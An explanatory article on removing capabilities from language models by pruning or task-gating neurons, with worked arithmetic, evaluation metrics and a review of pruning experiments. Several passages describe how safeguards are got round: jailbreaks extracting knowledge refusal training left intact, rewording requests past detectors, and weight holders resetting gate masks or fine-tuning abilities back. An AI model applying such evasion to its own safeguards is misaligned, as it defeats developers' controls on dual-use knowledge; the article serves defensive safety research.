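# Removing a capability from a neural network: pruning neurons or gating them by task

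## What it means to remove a capability, and two ways to do it

Removing a capability from a neural network means making the network bad at one kind of task while keeping it as good as before at the others. Most of the research concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, in which a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) handles translation, programming, chemistry questions and much else. A developer can remove one of these abilities by pruning, which deletes the parts of the network that serve it, or by gating, which keeps those parts but switches them off only for certain inputs or users. Both techniques were first used for purposes other than safety. Engineers pruned networks to make them smaller and cheaper to run, and researchers on continual learning (teaching a network one task after another) used gates to stop a new task from overwriting an old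 one.

The word "capability" has no agreed technical meaning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) defines it informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task, which is enough for most purposes. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability if its average score on a fixed range of queries and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even after small rewordings. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can still bring out, from absent ones, which the model could gain only through training. Much of the dispute over removal methods is about whether they leave a capability absent or only latent.

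To remove a capability, researchers need data that represent it. A forget set represents the forbidden task, which the network should no longer do, and a retain set represents the permitted tasks. Any loss of performance on the permitted tasks is collateral damage. Both sets are samples, and a capability always covers more than the examples chosen to represent it.

### Why a developer would want a capability gone

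The most common motive is to prevent misuse. Much useful knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful ends as well as good ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the examples of cybersecurity, which can help people patch a vulnerability or exploit it, and virology, which both vaccine researchers and designers of pathogens need. Roland and colleagues argue that without some way to tell users apart, a developer must either release such a capability to everyone or forfeit its benefits. Data filtering, which means training a model from scratch without the dangerous material, could produce a separate model for each class of user, but every set of permissions would need its own training run, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

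A developer may want to remove a capability because a task doesn't require it, even if it isn't dangerous. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) starts from least privilege, the rule in computer security that each request should get only the access it needs. An airline's booking assistant doesn't need to do organic chemistry, though its underlying model probably can. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) adds that developers may want to remove personal data and copyrighted text.

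The reason for removing a capability affects the choice of method. Permanent deletion is the natural choice if nobody should have the capability, but a hospital laboratory's legitimate need for virology is a reason to keep a switch. The reason for removal also affects the evidence, because researchers often experiment on harmless substitutes for dangerous capabilities. Pochinkov and Schoots removed programming ability, which is powerful, has many datasets and poses limited risk in a research setting. How far such results carry over to weapons-related biology is partly a guess.

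### Neurons, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it, which is why researchers speak of a "residual stream" (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). Attention layers carry information between token positions. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. They typically hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters (Knittel and Pfister, *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, 2026).

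Leaving out some constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

W_out · σ(W_in · z)

where z is the token's vector from the residual stream, rescaled to a standard size. The matrix W_in turns z into a longer list of numbers, usually several times as long. The function σ acts on each of those numbers separately; a common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W_out then maps the long list back to the length of the stream.

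A neuron is one entry in that long middle list. Neuron number i has a row of W_in, call it w_i, and a column of W_out, call it v_i. Its activation is a_i = σ(w_i · z), which is large when z matches the pattern in the row. The layer's whole output is then a sum with one term for each neuron:

a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Zeroing neuron i deletes the term a_i v_i and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. Suppose a layer has three neurons with columns (1, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 2), and their activations on some input are 2, 0 and 0.5. The output is (2, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). Removing the first neuron changes the output to (0, 1). Removing only the second has no effect because its activation is 0 on this input, though it might contribute a lot on another. Selective removal depends on the fact that deleting a neuron does harm only on inputs where the neuron is active.

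In a real model, the harm then spreads, because later layers take the altered stream as input and their neurons' activations change in response. Pochinkov and Schoots delete a feed-forward neuron by setting its row, column and constant term to zero. They justify zero as the resting value by pointing to the large spike at zero in the distribution of activations. If a neuron's activation is usually at some other value, zeroing it also removes a constant that later layers depend on. Knittel and Pfister therefore replaced the masked activations with averages in their own tests of how neurons depend on each other.

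There is a trap in the vocabulary. Many recent models use a variant of the feed-forward layer with a built-in "gate", which Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, write as

W_down · (σ(W_gate · z) ⊙ W_up · z)

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. This inner gate is an ordinary learned part of the network. It scales every neuron on every input and has no connection with whether a task is forbidden, so a model full of "gated linear units" is not a gated model in the sense that matters here.

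### Which neurons, and when

Descriptions of this research sometimes call a removal "indiscriminate", and the word blurs two separate questions. It can mean that the researchers picked neurons at random, without asking what the neurons do. It can also mean that the neurons stay off for every input, whether or not anyone has asked for the forbidden task. A mask makes the difference plain. Write the layer as

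W_out · (m ⊙ σ(W_in · z))

where m is a list of ones and zeros, with a zero for each neuron that is off. One question is how the zeros got their places. The other is whether m is the same for all inputs or changes with a task signal, the information that sets the gate. The answers combine freely.

| How the neurons are chosen | Off for every input | Off only under a task signal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | **Random pruning**: delete neurons without regard to any task | **Random gating**: give each task its own random mask |
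| By a score | **Selective pruning**: delete the neurons that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set | **Selective gating**: switch off the parts that serve the forbidden task, for some inputs or users |

Random pruning is mostly a baseline. Pochinkov and Schoots use it to check that their selective pruning does more than pruning the same number of neurons at random. They score each neuron by dividing its importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set, and they usually measure importance as the average size of the neuron's activation.

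Random gating comes from continual learning. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting*, proposed a scheme in which each task activates a mostly non-overlapping set of units. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a version in which the network stores one random mask per task, and each mask silences 80% of the hidden activations. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, writes the idea as y = W(g ⊙ x), where each entry of g is 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. All this work aimed to preserve old abilities, and the networks learned with their masks in place, so putting random masks on a language model that has already been trained would be a different experiment.

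Selective gating often acts on units other than individual neurons. Rauba and colleagues replace a weight matrix W with a product BA and keep only the first r components of that product. Lowering r, the rank, for a given request reduces what the layer can compute. Roland and colleagues switch off whole modules, each a group of neurons that they set aside for one subject during training.

If the task signal is perfect and the gate closes only when an input calls for the forbidden task, permitted inputs run through an unchanged network, so even a random mask causes no collateral damage. Random pruning disables neurons for every input and therefore damages performance on all tasks. An experiment that compares random pruning with selective gating changes both which neurons are disabled and when, so better results from gating would not show that choosing the right neurons had helped.

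That argument weakens when the signal identifies a user instead of a task. For a user without clearance, the gate stays closed even during permitted work, so any shared neurons the gate controls are unavailable for every answer. Choosing neurons carefully then matters almost as much as it does in pruning. The same is true when a single request mixes permitted and forbidden material.

### Where the task signal comes from

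Rauba and colleagues divide a gated system into a monitor that collects signals about a request, an allocator that turns those signals into a decision, and an enforcer that applies the decision inside the network. The system's security depends heavily on who can influence the monitor.

In small experiments, the signal is usually a task label that the experimenter supplies with the input, and no one else is involved who could tamper with it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that such work often assumes the task is always clear to the network. This isn't guaranteed for a deployed chatbot, and if users picked the label themselves, say from a menu, they could pick a false one.

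A detector infers the task from the request or from the network's internal state. Li and colleagues recorded the feed-forward activations that forget-set questions produce, drew a box around their average, and treated any later query whose activations fell inside the box as forbidden. Their system then stops and returns a fixed error message, so it uses the detector to refuse requests rather than to gate the capability. Users can't edit a detector's output directly, but they write the text it depends on, so they can reword or split up a request until it passes. Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, either taking ability away from an honest user or leaving the capability on when it should be off.

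The gate can also depend on the user's credentials instead of the prompt. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) sets the gate from trusted metadata attached to the request, and treats a request with missing or malformed metadata as unauthorised. The attacker in its threat model may type anything, including a claim to be an administrator, but cannot alter the policy record, the weights or the host machine. To tamper with the gate, an attacker would have to breach the operator's own systems. An attacker could still get access through a stolen account, and a vetted user could misuse the capability, because credentials do not show why someone is asking.

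A password typed into the prompt offers much less protection than a real credential. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that the password is ordinary input text, and that an adversary can often bring out the locked behaviour without it by using worked demonstrations or fine-tuning (a short round of further training).

### Query access and weight access

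The discussion of signals so far assumes that the operator runs the model. A person with query access can send requests and receive outputs but cannot change the weights or the gate. A person with weight access has a copy of the parameters. Anyone can get a copy for an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its parameters for download.

An ordinary gate is close to useless against someone who has the model's weights. The mask is a setting in the program that runs the model, and whoever runs the program can set it to all ones, which disables the gate. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) therefore limit their claims in *Capability-Gated Language Models* to query access, where the gateway fixes the user's identity before a request reaches the model. El Feghali and colleagues similarly point out that the rank-lowering design of Rauba and colleagues protects nothing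 once outsiders have the weights.

Pruning is harder to undo than gating when a model's weights are published, because the file has zeros in place of the deleted weights. Anyone who has the file can still train the model further and may rebuild the ability in the remaining neurons. A developer can also turn a gate into a deletion before release. Anthropic describes modules that trusted deployments keep and that the developer can delete from other deployments.

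El Feghali and colleagues publish all the weights, but in an arrangement that shows none of the private capabilities in their tests. Authorised users get a secret key that lists which neurons and attention heads to swap between layers, rearranging about 5% of the parameters. Outsiders have the same weights but don't know which arrangement restores the private capabilities, and there is no mask they could reset to recover them.

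### Removal and refusal

A model that refuses a task can still do it. For example, after refusal training, a model trained on the virology literature declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, but a jailbreak, a prompt built to get around that training, may still extract a correct protocol. If the capability has been removed, the model answers the same jailbreak, but the answer is wrong or empty. Output filters belong with refusal because they leave the capability in place. Vanagas and colleagues likewise distinguish a gate, which removes the capability, from a filter, which withholds its output. Gating and refusal differ less in practice when a detector supplies the task signal, because a request that slips past the detector defeats both.

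In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard, under which removal means retraining without the data or using a method proven to come close to that. They class edits that only make unwanted outputs less likely as suppression. Pruning a trained model is suppression by that test, however low its accuracy on the forbidden task falls. Even retraining does not guarantee what the model will output, since it can generalise to the missing material from the data it did see. Similarly, for gating, Huang and Singh can verify that the restricted parameters took no part in an unauthorised answer, but they do not claim that the rest of the model is unable to do the task.

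## How removal and collateral damage are measured, with a worked example

An experiment on removing a capability needs at least two scores, one on the forbidden task and one on the permitted tasks, because a method can easily do well on one alone. Zeroing every weight in a network removes its ability to do the forbidden task but also the permitted ones, and leaving the network untouched preserves both. The choice of measure can make a method look much better or worse at removing the forbidden capability while keeping the rest.

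### Accuracy and relative drop

The simplest measure is accuracy before and after the removal. Many studies measure it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the questions and a fine-tuning method for removing the knowledge they test. On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the method cut accuracy in biology from 65.5% to 29.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Another method in the same comparison lowered biology accuracy by 6 points and MMLU accuracy by 13, so it damaged general knowledge more than the knowledge it was meant to remove.

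Zephyr's biology score fell by 36.2 percentage points, or 55% of the original score. Li and colleagues use the second form, reporting performance relative to the original model. This works well for programming or arithmetic, where guessing scores almost nothing, but it understates removal on a four-option test, where guessing scores about 25%. Zephyr originally scored 40.5 points above that level, and it lost 89% of that margin.

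A common correction is the chance-adjusted score

(accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the accuracy that guessing would give. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result, and on this scale Zephyr's biology fell from 0.54 to 0.06. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) sets c separately for each question, because its questions have anywhere from two to ten options.

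### The curve of one drop against the other

Most methods have an adjustable setting, such as the number of neurons to prune, so a single pair of scores describes only one value of that setting. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time, over 50 steps, and plotted the drop on the forget set against the drop on the retain set after each step. If the two drops are always equal, the method isn't selective. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, a 5% drop in accuracy on general text came with a drop of about 35% on code, and a 20% drop on general text came with a drop of about 80% on code.

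To compare methods, they reduce each curve to the largest gap between the two drops. This number doesn't show how much general accuracy was lost. The gap is 30 points at the first of these settings and 60 at the second, so the second scores higher, even though the model has lost a fifth of its general accuracy there, which few developers would accept. A developer with a fixed limit on collateral damage should read the curve at that limit.

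### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Accuracy measures only whether the model's top choice is right, while perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually follow. The lower those probabilities are on average, the higher the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the ratio of perplexity after the removal to perplexity before it. At one point on the OPT-6.7B curve, perplexity had risen 64-fold on code and twofold on general text.

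Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, combine two such ratios into one collateral damage ratio:

log(perplexity ratio on the permitted text) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A value near 0 means that the damage was mostly confined to the target text, and a value of 1 means that it spread evenly. The OPT figures give log 2 / log 64, or about 0.17. Su and colleagues applied gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget set and does nothing to protect other text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratios were 5.20 on the forgotten passages and 2.42 on unrelated ones, which gives about 0.54. The two values can't be used to rank the methods, because code differs from ordinary prose far more than one Wikipedia topic differs from another.

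Perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can still answer. In the same gradient-ascent models, perplexity on the forgotten passages rose almost fivefold, but accuracy on questions about them fell only from 61.4% to 52.1%. Perplexity is more useful for limiting general damage, because a model can keep answering multiple-choice questions correctly while its prose becomes incoherent. Vanagas and colleagues therefore accepted a configuration only if it raised perplexity on general text by no more than 10%.

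Measures based on output probabilities can also distinguish removal from refusal. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, built a gate that rotates the residual stream when a query resembles the forget set. As a control, they had the same gate add an instruction to refuse instead. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the model gave the correct answers less probability. The rotation scored 0.68 and the refusal 0.13, because a model instructed to withhold an answer still assigns it a high probability.

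These scores don't show whether a little more training would restore the capability, and finding that out requires a recovery test. They also don't show whether a probe could still read the answer from the network's internal state.

### Why scores count only down to chance

Guessing on a four-option test gives an accuracy of about 25%. To score only 10%, a model must recognise many of the right answers and avoid them, so the lower score doesn't indicate better removal. Vanagas and colleagues therefore gave no credit for reducing accuracy below chance when they searched for configurations. Otherwise, settings that scramble the model's answers would have ranked above settings that remove its knowledge.

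The starting score matters too, because an intervention can only suppress answers the model was getting right. Their full model answered 67.6% of the biology questions correctly but only 43.2% of the cybersecurity questions, and cybersecurity looked much harder to suppress. When they compared only questions the model had initially answered correctly, matched for its confidence, they could no longer detect a difference between the two subjects.

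A model that lacks the tested knowledge can often score above 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues then dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly. On the remaining questions, models they had trained from scratch on filtered data still scored 34% and 35%, compared with 43% for a model trained on unfiltered data.

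*SHRED* (2026) gives another reason why a model without the forbidden data may still beat chance. Many WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the texts meant to represent the subject. In cybersecurity, only 46% of the correct answers share even one long keyword with those texts, and many of the matches are coincidences.

The score of a model that never saw the forbidden data is therefore a better target than 25%. A method that scores well below that target may have broken something besides the knowledge, such as the ability to handle multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues have some evidence of this kind from comparing data filtering with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful text. Circuit breaking looked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did when the model had to rate each answer without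 seeing the others.

### Why the retain set needs subjects close to the forbidden one

In the WMDP experiment, the average MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forbidden ones. Averaging over many subjects hides such losses. If one of 57 equally weighted subjects falls by 40 points, the average falls by only 0.7 points.

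Su and colleagues measured how damage spreads, using 100 forget sets drawn from Wikipedia articles. Under gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose 5.20-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.80-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.42-fold on different subjects. The order was the same for both models and all three removal algorithms they tested. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern, finding that damage was greatest on the retain examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set.

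A retain set made up of history and philosophy would therefore make almost any method look good. Vanagas and colleagues report results separately for an adjacent and a distant group of subjects. The adjacent group contains college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the distant group contains philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics.

Measured collateral damage depends on where researchers draw the boundary of the subject they want to remove. *The WMDP Benchmark* counts the loss of introductory virology as a flaw in its own method. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their measure of benign biology because it overlaps too much with what they wanted to remove. A drop in virology scores would therefore count as collateral damage in the first study but not in the second, so their collateral figures are not directly comparable.

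Testing on separate forget and retain sets can also miss failures that appear when a single query contains both kinds of material. *BLUR* (2025) joined forget and retain questions into single queries, and methods that had looked effective on separate queries failed.

### Why a configuration needs fresh test data

Test scores are noisy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives 95% intervals of about ±2 points on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and more than ±4 on the 408 chemistry questions. Testing the same questions before and after a removal cancels some of this noise, but a change of one or two points on a small set is still weak evidence of a real effect.

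The noise biases the result when researchers try many configurations and keep the best. Suppose 100 configurations have no effect, and each measured drop is typically off by 3 points. The configuration with the largest measured drop will appear to lower the score on the forbidden task by about 7.5 points. Tested again on new questions, it will on average show no drop. Similarly, choosing the configuration with the least measured collateral damage makes the damage look smaller than it is.

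The remedy is to choose a configuration on one set of questions and report its score on another. Vanagas and colleagues split every benchmark in half before measuring anything. The chemistry configuration they chose lowered accuracy by 16.0 points on the half used for the search, but by only 5.3 points on the other half. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, which is a milder form of the same problem.

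### A network with three neurons

This example uses a network with three neurons, h1, h2 and h3, each with an activation of 1. The permitted task's output is h1 + h2 and the forbidden task's output is h2 + h3, so both tasks depend on h2. Each output is 2 in the intact network, and each task's performance is the share of its output that remains after pruning or gating.

Suppose that a developer prunes two neurons at random. There are three equally likely pairs:

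- Without h1 and h2, the permitted task has nothing left and the forbidden task has half.
- Without h1 and h3, each task has half left.
- Without h2 and h3, the permitted task has half left and the forbidden task has nothing.

On average each task keeps a third of its output. Selective pruning does better, but it can't fully remove the forbidden task without damaging the permitted one, because both use h2. Pruning only h3 halves the forbidden task's output and leaves the permitted task's unchanged. If h2 is pruned too, the forbidden task's output falls to zero, but the permitted task's is halved. A gate with a correct task signal switches off h2 and h3 only when the input calls for the forbidden task, so it removes that task's output without reducing the permitted task's.

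| Neurons switched off | When | Permitted output left | Forbidden output left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | Always | 1/3 on average | 1/3 on average |
| h3 | Always | All | 1/2 |
| h2 and h3 | Always | 1/2 | None |
| Two at random | Only on forbidden inputs | All | 1/3 on average |
| h2 and h3 | Only on forbidden inputs | All | None |

The same pattern holds in larger networks where each task reads n equally important neurons and a share s of them serves both tasks. The score is the share of the forbidden task that remains plus the share of the permitted task that is lost, so lower is better. Doing nothing scores 1. Random pruning also scores 1 on average, however many neurons it removes, because it damages both tasks equally. Selective pruning can lower the score to s by first removing the neurons that only the forbidden task reads. Each shared neuron it removes after that takes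 1/n from both tasks, so the score stays at s. A perfect gate scores 0, so it beats the best possible pruning by s, which is one half in the three-neuron network.

In real networks, neurons differ in importance, and accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to output. Vanagas and colleagues point out that an answer stays correct as long as the right option leads the others by any margin. If the forbidden task in the example needed an output of only 0.8 to give the right answer, removing h3 would leave an output of 1 and an accuracy of 100%. Removing h2 as well would reduce accuracy to zero. Removing neurons one at a time can therefore seem to have no effect for several steps and then suddenly work, and collateral damage can appear just as abruptly.

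### When the task signal is wrong

The gate in the example never errs, but a real detector can miss forbidden inputs or close the gate on permitted ones. The catch rate (also called recall) is the share of forbidden inputs on which the gate closes, and the misfire rate is the share of permitted inputs on which it closes.

The following numbers are invented. With the relevant neurons on, a model scores 90% on both tasks. With them off, it scores 30% on the forbidden task and 75% on the permitted one. Pruning those neurons gives 30% and 75% for good. A gate with a catch rate of 95% and a misfire rate of 2% gives

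forbidden task: 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 90 = 33.0%

permitted task: 0.02 × 75 + 0.98 × 90 = 89.7%

Performance with the gate is 3 points higher on the forbidden task than with pruning, and 14.7 points higher on the permitted one. If the catch rate falls to 50%, performance on the forbidden task returns to 60%, no matter what the gate does once it closes. *REDaCT* (2026), a system that removes leaks of forgotten information from a reasoning model's chain of thought, has the same limit, since it can't remove a leak that its detector misses. In its hardest test, the detector fired too late on 2 of 400 chains, a catch rate of 99.5%.

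The two kinds of error usually trade off against each other. In Li and colleagues' detector, the size of the box around the forbidden activations determines both error rates. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box reaching 15 standard deviations from the average contained nearly all the mathematics questions. Boxes reaching up to 20 contained no programming questions, and larger ones contained a few. Subjects this distinct leave a comfortable range of settings, but virology for vaccines and virology for weapons might leave none.

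Turani and colleagues report real measurements to compare with the invented numbers, although they alter activations instead of switching neurons off. With their gate, a score for general usefulness stayed within 0.01 of the original model's in every Llama test. Without the gate, they applied a single fixed alteration to every input, and their smallest model's score fell to zero. The ungated version also replaced several topic-specific alterations with one, so the gate may not explain the whole difference.

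The arithmetic assumes the detector's errors are independent of how hard a question is for the model. If the detector mostly misses the forbidden questions that the model answers best, more of the capability survives than the formula predicts. Misfires probably cluster near the forbidden subject. If a tenth of permitted requests concern virology and all the misfires fall on them, an overall misfire rate of 2% means the gate wrongly closes for one in five permitted virology requests.

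Attackers deliberately break the assumption. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of working, five attempts would have a 23% chance of at least one success. For someone who found a wording that always worked, the model's forbidden score would be 90%.

### When a gate beats pruning

The same arithmetic gives a condition for preferring a gate to pruning the same neurons. Let F be the number of points that the forbidden task loses when the neurons are off, and P the number that the permitted task loses. Let w be how many points of permitted performance a developer would give up to remove one more point of the forbidden task. The gate is better when

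P × (1 − misfire rate) > w × F × (1 − catch rate)

In the invented example, P is 15 and F is 60. If the gate misfires 2% of the time and points on the permitted and forbidden tasks are weighted equally, the gate is better if it catches more than 75.5% of forbidden inputs. If a point on the forbidden task is weighted ten times as heavily, as it might be when the task involves weapons, the gate has to catch more than 97.5%.

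The analysis predicts that gating's advantage over pruning grows when tasks share more neurons, because sharing raises P, and shrinks when the signal has more errors. If no other task uses the forbidden task's neurons, P is zero, and pruning them works better than any gate that sometimes misses the forbidden task.

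## Pruning experiments on trained language models

Ordinary training isn't designed to produce neurons that serve mainly one task, so researchers look for them by ranking a model's neurons, deleting the highest-ranked ones and testing what the model can still do. Pochinkov and Schoots did this for programming ability. The first version of their paper, *Dissecting Large Language Models*, appeared at a workshop in 2023, and later pruning studies use much of its design.

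### How Pochinkov and Schoots chose the neurons

They ran sample text through a model, recorded each neuron's activation z on every token, and tried four measures of how important a neuron is to a dataset:

- frequency, the share of tokens on which z is above zero
- mean absolute activation, the average of |z|
- root mean square, the square root of the average of z²
- standard deviation, which shows how far z typically strays from its own average

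The four measures of importance can give very different results. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 on every token, and another has 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.1. The second neuron is ten times as important as the first by root mean square, but a hundredth as important by frequency. The first has no importance by standard deviation, because its activation never varies.

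A neuron's score compares its importance on the two datasets:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the second neuron is active on one code token in a hundred but on only one token in ten thousand of ordinary prose, it scores about 100 by mean absolute activation and about 10 by root mean square. The ratio favours neurons that are selective, even if they contribute little. A neuron averaging 0.002 on code and 0.0001 on prose scores 20, so it goes before one that averages 5 and 0.5 and scores 10. Pochinkov and Schoots found their usual measure, mean absolute activation, the most reliable of the four. The choice hardly mattered for the feed-forward neurons of OPT, but it mattered a good deal for those of Galactica, another model from Meta.

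Other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part, so every score was recalculated on the pruned model after each of the 50 pruning steps. This made only a modest difference. Deleting the same number of neurons in one pass worked about as well early on, but later the model's performance on code sometimes improved as more neurons were deleted.

### What the models lost

The language models came from four families (OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa), and the largest had about 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the forget set was code in many programming languages, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, minus the material labelled as coming from GitHub. The goal of a second experiment was to remove Python while keeping other code. The goal of a third was to remove an image classifier's ability to recognise birds while keeping the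 other classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Each text measurement used a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions, and all the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

Pruning cut OPT-6.7B's accuracy on code by about 35% and its accuracy on general text by 5%. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from prose, while birds separated well from other images. Some single image classes could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy on the rest. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, pruning cut accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and accuracy on the other classes only from 89.8% to 89.4%. A classifier trained without rocket images scored 90.1% on those other classes. Programming is a far broader target than rockets, and much of what a model uses for programming also serves other tasks.

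A smaller experiment on toxic comments shows that pruning can abruptly ruin a model's general performance. After one step, which removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons, Llama 2 7B wrote no comments above the toxicity threshold, compared with 1.5% before, and its MMLU score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second step of the same size could bring MMLU down to 0% and push perplexity above 100,000. Still no comments crossed the toxicity threshold, but overall toxicity rose because the model was producing garbled text. Pruning only attention neurons never caused this collapse, so Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that the second step had removed a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers.

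### Feed-forward neurons and attention neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned neurons inside the attention layers. They defined these neurons as the values that an attention head has gathered from other tokens but not yet written back to the residual stream. The table gives the largest gap, in points, between the accuracy drop on code and the drop on general text across the 50 steps. Dropout switches off random units at each training step.

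| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | Yes |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | Yes |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | Yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | No |

Feed-forward neurons were the better target in three of the four models, but in Pythia the two kinds of neuron tied. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and so make it harder to remove. The results suggested the opposite, and they now suspect that dropout makes neurons specialise, but this is a guess because only one model was trained without dropout. The four families also differ in their activation functions and in whether their layers have constant terms, so settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

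Deleting whole attention heads worked worst. In OPT-1.3B, it produced a gap of 15.1 points on a variant of the accuracy measure, compared with 37.6 for deleting individual attention neurons and 65.6 for deleting feed-forward neurons.

### What next-token accuracy on code leaves out

Next-token accuracy on code is the share of tokens in real source files that the model predicts correctly with its top guess. Many of those tokens are spaces, line breaks and brackets, and others belong to comments in plain English. Pochinkov and Schoots partly corrected for this with a version of the measure that skips the 50 most common tokens, and pruning looked slightly more selective by that version.

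Neither version tests whether the pruned model can write a program that runs. One wrong token can break a program, so a model that has lost 35% of its next-token accuracy may already be useless for programming, in which case the figure understates how much of the capability was removed. The figure could also overstate the removal, because a model might lose the conventions of source files but still be able to explain in English how a sorting algorithm works, which the forget set would barely measure. Pochinkov and Schoots themselves ask whether they removed the handling of code-like text or the knowledge of programming principles.

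A fall in top-guess accuracy can also mean that the right answer has slipped a few places down the model's ranking. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, studied this in Qwen3-8B after a standard compression method had deleted half its weights. On questions that the pruned model could still get right from a list of options but could no longer answer unaided, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5. On a fixed set of questions, pruning cut the accuracy of the model's top answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer in ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. In Swahili, adding one worked example to the prompt shrank the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points.

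That method was meant to preserve abilities, so it may do shallower damage than deleting neurons because they serve a task. There is some evidence of this for code. The 65.6-point gap in OPT-1.3B comes from a measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right token is anywhere in the model's top ten, so for much of the code the right token must have dropped out of the top ten rather than slipped a few places. However, no one tried worked examples on these models, and the right prompt might recover even a low-ranked answer.

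### What to put in place of a deleted neuron

Deleting a neuron means fixing its activation at some value. Zero is the most obvious choice, but other options include the neuron's average or most frequent activation. Any fixed value can be folded into the layer's constant terms, so these alternatives are as permanent as zeroing.

The choice of replacement value matters because replacing a neuron's output deletes the information it carried about the input and can also feed later layers a value that rarely or never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect "spoofing". If a neuron normally outputs 3 and rises to 5 when it detects code, setting it to 0 disturbs every input, including ordinary prose. Setting it to 3 removes the signal for code without affecting prose.

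To separate the two effects, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. Let L(a) be the model's average loss when a component's output is fixed at a. If the replacement is instead drawn at random, independently of the input, the expected loss is an average of L(a) over the possible values, which can't be lower than the minimum of L(a). The best constant therefore does no more harm than any other replacement that ignores the input, and any extra harm from another such replacement must come from spoofing. They tested this on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean, so most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task was a side effect of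 zeroing it.

Those components are much larger than single neurons, and the task is narrow. The effect was smaller when Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared replacement values on individual attention neurons in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). They replaced the activations of a randomly chosen half of the neurons and measured next-token accuracy with each replacement value. Their "peak ablation" uses each neuron's most frequent activation, and resampling uses activations from an unrelated input.

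| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Most frequent activation | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resampled | 26–30% | 18–27% |

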